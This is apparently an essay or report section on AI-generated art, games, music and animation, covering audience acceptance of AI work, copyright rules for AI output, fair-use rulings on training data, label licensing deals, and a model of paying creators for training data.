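Among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated picture as their favorite, slightly below AI's 52 percent share of the pictures. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of participants had an AI-generated favorite that they believed a human had made. The same mistake could explain how AI tracks get into the playlists of people who disapprove of them. Because people can also make this mistake when buying, sales of unlabeled work, including most AI books, can't show whether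 buyers accept AI.

### Paying for a human designer

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this claim with real money. Some participants designed simple computer games by telling an AI coding agent what to change, while a language model designed other games by giving the same agent a single instruction. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on.

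In the first of the studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers' games. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Also telling some buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

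The human designers were strangers to the buyers, and an AI had written the code for their games too. The experiment therefore tests whether buyers will pay extra for some human involvement, not what a fan would pay for a favorite artist's work, which is what the objection about bedroom musicians concerns. Abel and Johnson came a little closer to testing that by giving readers an author's biography, but probably few of those readers were already fans of Brown.

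### Characters without a known maker

Animation may be less exposed to this objection than music, because viewers usually follow a character. Most people who love Buzz Lightyear couldn't name anyone who animated him, so they have less reason to miss the animators. Several actors have voiced Mickey Mouse since Walt Disney first did it in 1928, and the character has survived every change. The games experiment also resembles animation more than pop music, because players rarely know who designed a small game.

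Fans of Hatsune Miku, a singer who doesn't exist, buy concert tickets and merchandise, which artificial performers supposedly can't sell. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media released her in 2007 as a voice for Vocaloid, a program that sings any words and melody a user enters. The illustrator KEI drew her as a 16-year-old with long turquoise pigtails. She has since filled concert halls as a projected image with a live band, and in 2014 she opened for Lady Gaga.

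But people made nearly everything Miku's fans hear. Her voice comes from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita, and thousands of amateur and professional songwriters have written her songs. Many listeners follow particular songwriters. Kenshi Yonezu first became known for the Vocaloid songs he released as Hachi, and later became one of Japan's most successful singers under his own name. Miku's popularity is therefore good evidence that audiences accept an invented performer, but it does little to show that they would accept songs no person made.

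Neuro-sama, an animated character who has streamed on Twitch since 2022, is a harder case for the objection. A language model produces what she says. In January 2025 her viewers set a Twitch record for a "hype train", a burst of subscriptions and donations, so fans will give money directly to such a character. But her programmer, who goes by Vedal, often appears with her, and their arguments are a large part of the show, so some of the money may be for him.

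Small animation teams often depend on a known person as well. Many fans of *The Amazing Digital Circus* know its creator, Gooseworx, by name, and Nina Paley put the end of her own marriage into *Sita Sings the Blues*. A studio can sell a sequel with characters viewers already like, but an unknown animator has none, so at first the animator's own story may be one of the few reasons to try the film.

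The "Italian brainrot" creatures that spread on TikTok in early 2025 are the clearest examples of popular AI-made characters with no famous maker. They include Tralalero Tralala, a shark in sneakers, and Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. Children learned their names, companies sold toys and cards of them, and a Roblox game based on them, *Steal a Brainrot*, had more than 20 million players at once later that year. The creatures' fame seems to have done little for the people who first posted them, since children who want the toys have no reason to ask who invented the characters.

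## Who owns the training material and the output

Under American law, copyright, the exclusive right to copy, adapt and sell a work, requires a human author. An AI-generated picture of a character like Ballerina Cappuccina may therefore have no owner, and if it has none, a toymaker has little reason to pay the character's inventor. A bedroom musician met the requirement by playing and singing. Jack Rutter's "Put Your Records On" was a cover, but he owned the recording until he signed it away, so he had something to offer Columbia.

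Other musicians also had no claim on a home studio, because equipment such as the Portastudio was made without using their songs. Music generators, however, were trained on huge numbers of existing recordings, and record labels have sued the companies that built them.

### What copyright covers in AI output

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that authors can use AI as an assistant without losing their copyright. In the Office's view, they own what they expressed themselves but not what the model added, and a text prompt alone doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

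The Office reasons that a prompt conveys an idea and the model determines how it is expressed. As an example, it prompted Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, so the model supplied them, and it also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. In the Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times makes no difference, because copyright rewards authorship, not effort. By this reasoning, the 3,229 generations behind *Catacombs* would not by themselves give its director a copyright in any single shot.

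When a client describes a picture to an illustrator, the illustrator is the author and can sign the rights over to the client. A model can't own rights or sign a contract, so a game company that replaces its illustrators with a generator saves their fees but may lose the right to stop others from copying its pictures.

People can still own the parts of an AI-generated work that they made themselves. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had a model turn it into a realistic picture. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the lines and shapes from the drawing that were still visible, but not the realistic skin or the lighting. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual Midjourney images.

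Some legal scholars disagree with the rule on prompts. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that writing a prompt should count as authorship if it is detailed enough for the picture to reflect the person's own conception. The Office based its conclusion on the technology of January 2025 and did not rule this out for future tools. Filmmakers have since started writing prompts of 3,000 words.

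American courts have decided only the easiest case, in which a machine is named as the author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own, and he listed the machine as its author (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question of human authorship later. The appeals court's ruling doesn't settle whether a work can be copyrighted when a person directs the model.

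*Allen v. Perlmutter* may settle whether prompting can make someone the author of an AI-generated image. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because Allen would not exclude the parts that Midjourney had made, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen sued in 2024, complaining that he had "no recourse" against people who copied the picture. The case was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

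Allen might have won in China. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court also required a human author, but it found that a man who had used more than 150 prompts and adjusted the results was the author of a picture made with Stable Diffusion. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts, but it gives makers of AI comic dramas there a better argument for owning their images than American filmmakers have.

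### What a copier could take from a short film

Suppose a writer scripts a five-minute animated film about a lighthouse keeper and a talking heron, generates 50 shots from text prompts and edits them together. The table applies the Office's approach to this film.

| Part of the film | Who made it | What a copier could take freely |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The writer | The basic idea, but not the dialogue or the detailed plot |
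| Each generated shot | The model | The pictures and movement, without the dialogue |
| The heron's appearance | The model | The design, for a toy or another film |
| Order and timing of the shots | The writer | Separate shots, but not a sequence that keeps the writer's arrangement |
| Finished film | Both | Nothing beyond the parts above |

The writer can sue somebody who posts the whole film without permission, because that copies the script and the editing. But taking ten silent shots of the heron and building a different story around them probably does not infringe copyright. Copiers may be able to look up which parts are free to use, because anyone who registers a work has to disclose AI-generated material unless there is very little of it.

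South Korea reportedly registered the copyright in an AI-generated film, *AI Suro's Wife*, in 2023 on the basis of its human editing. The writer in the example could own more than the editing by drawing the heron first. If the drawing remained visible in the shots, copyright would cover the parts that came from it. The rough animation behind *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* should have the same effect. Filmmakers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an artistic one, to guide a model with their own drawings.

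A distributor pays for the exclusive right to show a film, and usually requires the maker to promise that they own it. The script and editing may be enough to support that promise. *Critterz*, for instance, has human screenwriters, so copyright would protect its script whatever tool made the pictures.

Licensing a character is harder, because a toy uses the character's appearance without the plot or the editing. If anyone can copy the heron, a toymaker gains little by paying for it. Trademark law can protect a name or picture that buyers recognize as a brand, but an unknown filmmaker has no such brand yet. This matters for small studios such as Glitch Productions, which could hardly use merchandise to pay for its free shows if every shop could sell the same toys.

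### Whether training is fair use

AI companies in the United States mostly defend training on other people's work as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to find fair use when the copying serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative.

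| Case | Date | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | June 2025 | Language model trained on books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | June 2025 | Language model trained on books | Fair use, on the evidence presented |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | September 2026, on appeal | Legal search tool developed from Westlaw's case summaries | Not fair use |

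Anthropic later settled with authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history, according to LexisNexis. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered claims over pirated copies, so it doesn't show what permission to train would cost.

In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). He thought such authors often could by arguing market dilution, meaning that a model can produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer, even if no AI book copies a sentence from theirs. The thirteen authors had no evidence of this, and Meta won. According to a slide by the law professor Contreras (2026), the ruling means that training is usually not fair use, but the authors' "poor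 lawyering" saved Meta. However, Chhabria's comments about other cases don't bind other judges.

Copyright normally prohibits copying but allows competition. A romance novelist can learn from a rival's books and then write new books that draw away the rival's readers. Judge William Alsup made this point in *Bartz*, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The flood of AI books is also hard to blame on any particular author's work, since a model trained without the thirteen authors' books would write almost as well.

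The second objection has a good answer. Courts also consider what would happen if everybody copied in the same way, and the combined effect on authors might be large if AI companies could train on all books freely. The first objection is harder to answer, because a judge who accepts dilution has to explain why competition from a machine that copied books during training should count when competition from a person who read them does not.

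Authors now have more evidence than they did in *Kadrey*. Chakrabarty, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and their colleagues found that revenue per book fell, and they present this as directly relevant to fair use. A defendant would surely dispute how much of the fall AI caused.

### The rulings since

The appeals court in *Ross* was the first in the country to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" because Ross had used Westlaw's material to build a competitor to Westlaw. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) sides with rights holders, arguing that the court's reasoning should worry generative AI companies facing copyright suits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson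 Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

The ruling may not help authors much against a general chatbot, which does many things that a novel doesn't. In February, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) described a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. A music generator looks more vulnerable because it was trained on songs and produces songs.

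The next important decision may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In a brief there, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that companies already sell licenses for AI training and that losing this income is a real harm. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) replies that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The rights holders' argument is partly circular, since companies need to buy training licenses only if training isn't fair use. But existing deals show that companies can license large catalogs.

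Cases about pictures are less advanced. Yang's *Framing the Future* (2025) reports that Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss most of the photo agency Getty Images' claims against Stability AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *Judge Thompson Denies Most of Stability AI Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The ruling means only that those claims could succeed if Getty proves the facts it alleges.

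### The precedent of sampling

Musicians have had a similar fight over sampling. In the 1980s, hip-hop producers built songs from pieces of other people's records, often without asking. In 1991 a federal judge in New York stopped the rapper Biz Markie from using part of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)", and Markie's label withdrew the album. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that even a guitar chord of about two seconds needed a license. (Another appeals court disagreed in 2016, in a case about Madonna's "Vogue".)

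Labels responded by insisting on permission for samples. A producer generally needs it from both the owner of the recording and the owner of the song, and either can refuse or demand a share of the income. Albums with dozens of samples became very expensive to make. De La Soul's *3 Feet High and Rising* (1989) did not reach streaming services until 2023, partly because of problems with its samples. Owners of old recordings had regained control over sampling, which had been a cheap way to make music, and bedroom producers were among those least able to pay for permission.

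AI companies' settlements with labels differ from sample clearance in important ways, though they look like the start of the same process. A sample comes from a particular record, so the record's owner can recognize it and name a price. An AI-generated song may contain no piece of any record, and American copyright in a recording doesn't cover an imitation of its sound, so the labels have to object mainly to the copying AI companies did during training. The number of songs involved is also much larger. A producer might clear 20 samples one at a time, but an AI company can't negotiate separately over millions of songs. It will prefer a few deals with owners of huge catalogs, which helps Universal far more than a self-released musician.

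### How labels and studios come back

Universal, Sony and Warner sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with both companies the next month and planned joint music-making platforms with them for 2026, according to PYMNTS, a business news site that cites Reuters. In December Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license characters for use in Sora.

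| Agreement | What the rights holder licenses | What users may do with their output, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Music for training and remixing | Play and share it inside Udio, without downloading it |
| Warner and Suno | Music for new models | Play and share it on free accounts; download a limited number of songs on paid ones |
| Disney and OpenAI | Characters for short videos | Share videos, a selection of which Disney could show on Disney+ |

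Udio's restriction makes it useless for bypassing a label, because users can't send the songs they make to DistroKid and sell them on Spotify. Bedroom musicians would have faced a similar restriction if tapes made on TEAC's Portastudio had played only on a Portastudio. Suno still lets paying users take songs elsewhere. Telisha Jones could therefore keep releasing Xania Monet's songs, though Suno would limit how many she could download without paying extra.

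Disney's license allowed fans to make videos with Disney characters, but making a video did not give them the right to sell toys of those characters. Fans also lost the tool when Sora closed.

The labels said artists could choose whether to take part, and the agreements may bring those artists new income. The agreements also give the labels influence over a tool that might have let musicians work without a label. If courts decide that training requires permission, a small AI company that can't afford such agreements will struggle to compete. The labels will have much less bargaining power if courts decide that training is fair use.

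### When paying creators increases displacement

Payments for training data would give illustrators who lose sales to a model trained on their pictures a share of the income they helped produce, and perhaps a reason to keep making new work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which such payments raise creators' incomes but reduce their sales.

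The market is a platform, such as a stock image site, that sells pictures made by illustrators and by AI. Two illustrators sell there, one better than the other, and customers' tastes vary between their styles. An AI picture fits each customer's taste exactly, but its quality depends on having both illustrators' work for training. An illustrator whose income doesn't cover their costs will leave and take their pictures out of the training data.

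Without payments for training, an illustrator stays if

α × D × P ≥ costs

where D is the number of pictures they sell, P is the price and α is the share of revenue they keep. With payments, the two illustrators also split the same share of AI revenue, so each stays if

α × (D × P + ½ × AI revenue) ≥ costs

The table shows one of the paper's numerical examples, with α at 30 percent, scaled to 1,000 customers and $10 per unit of value.

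| | Before AI | AI without payments | AI with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an illustrator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | None sold | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker illustrator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger illustrator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
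| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Consumer surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |

Without payments, the weaker illustrator earns $52, just enough to cover their costs. The platform would like to raise the price of human pictures to push more customers toward AI, but the illustrator would then leave and the AI pictures would get worse. With payments, the illustrator earns $763 without selling anything, so the platform can raise the price without losing the training data. The AI pictures then take over most of the market, even though they are no better or cheaper than before.

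Displacement doesn't impoverish the illustrators in this example, because both earn much more than they did before AI. Customers lose almost all their surplus. The platform makes about 9 percent less than it would without payments, so it would pay only if the law required it. Total gains still rise by about 5 percent.

The result depends heavily on there being only two illustrators. On a site with a million contributors, one person's departure would hardly affect the AI pictures, so the platform would have little reason to protect anyone's sales even without payments. Each person's payment would also be much smaller. The illustrators' share of AI revenue in the example is $1,526, or about $1.53 each if 1,000 people split it.

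The threat to leave also works only if leaving removes the pictures from training, so it has no effect on a company that already has a copy and the right to keep using it. If getting a good AI picture takes a lot of prompting, the weaker illustrator can keep some customers even with payments.

The model therefore isn't a strong argument against paying creators, especially for anyone concerned about their incomes. It does show that a payment can replace an illustrator's customers instead of helping the illustrator keep them. Luo and colleagues leave open whether illustrators who live on such payments would keep making new pictures.
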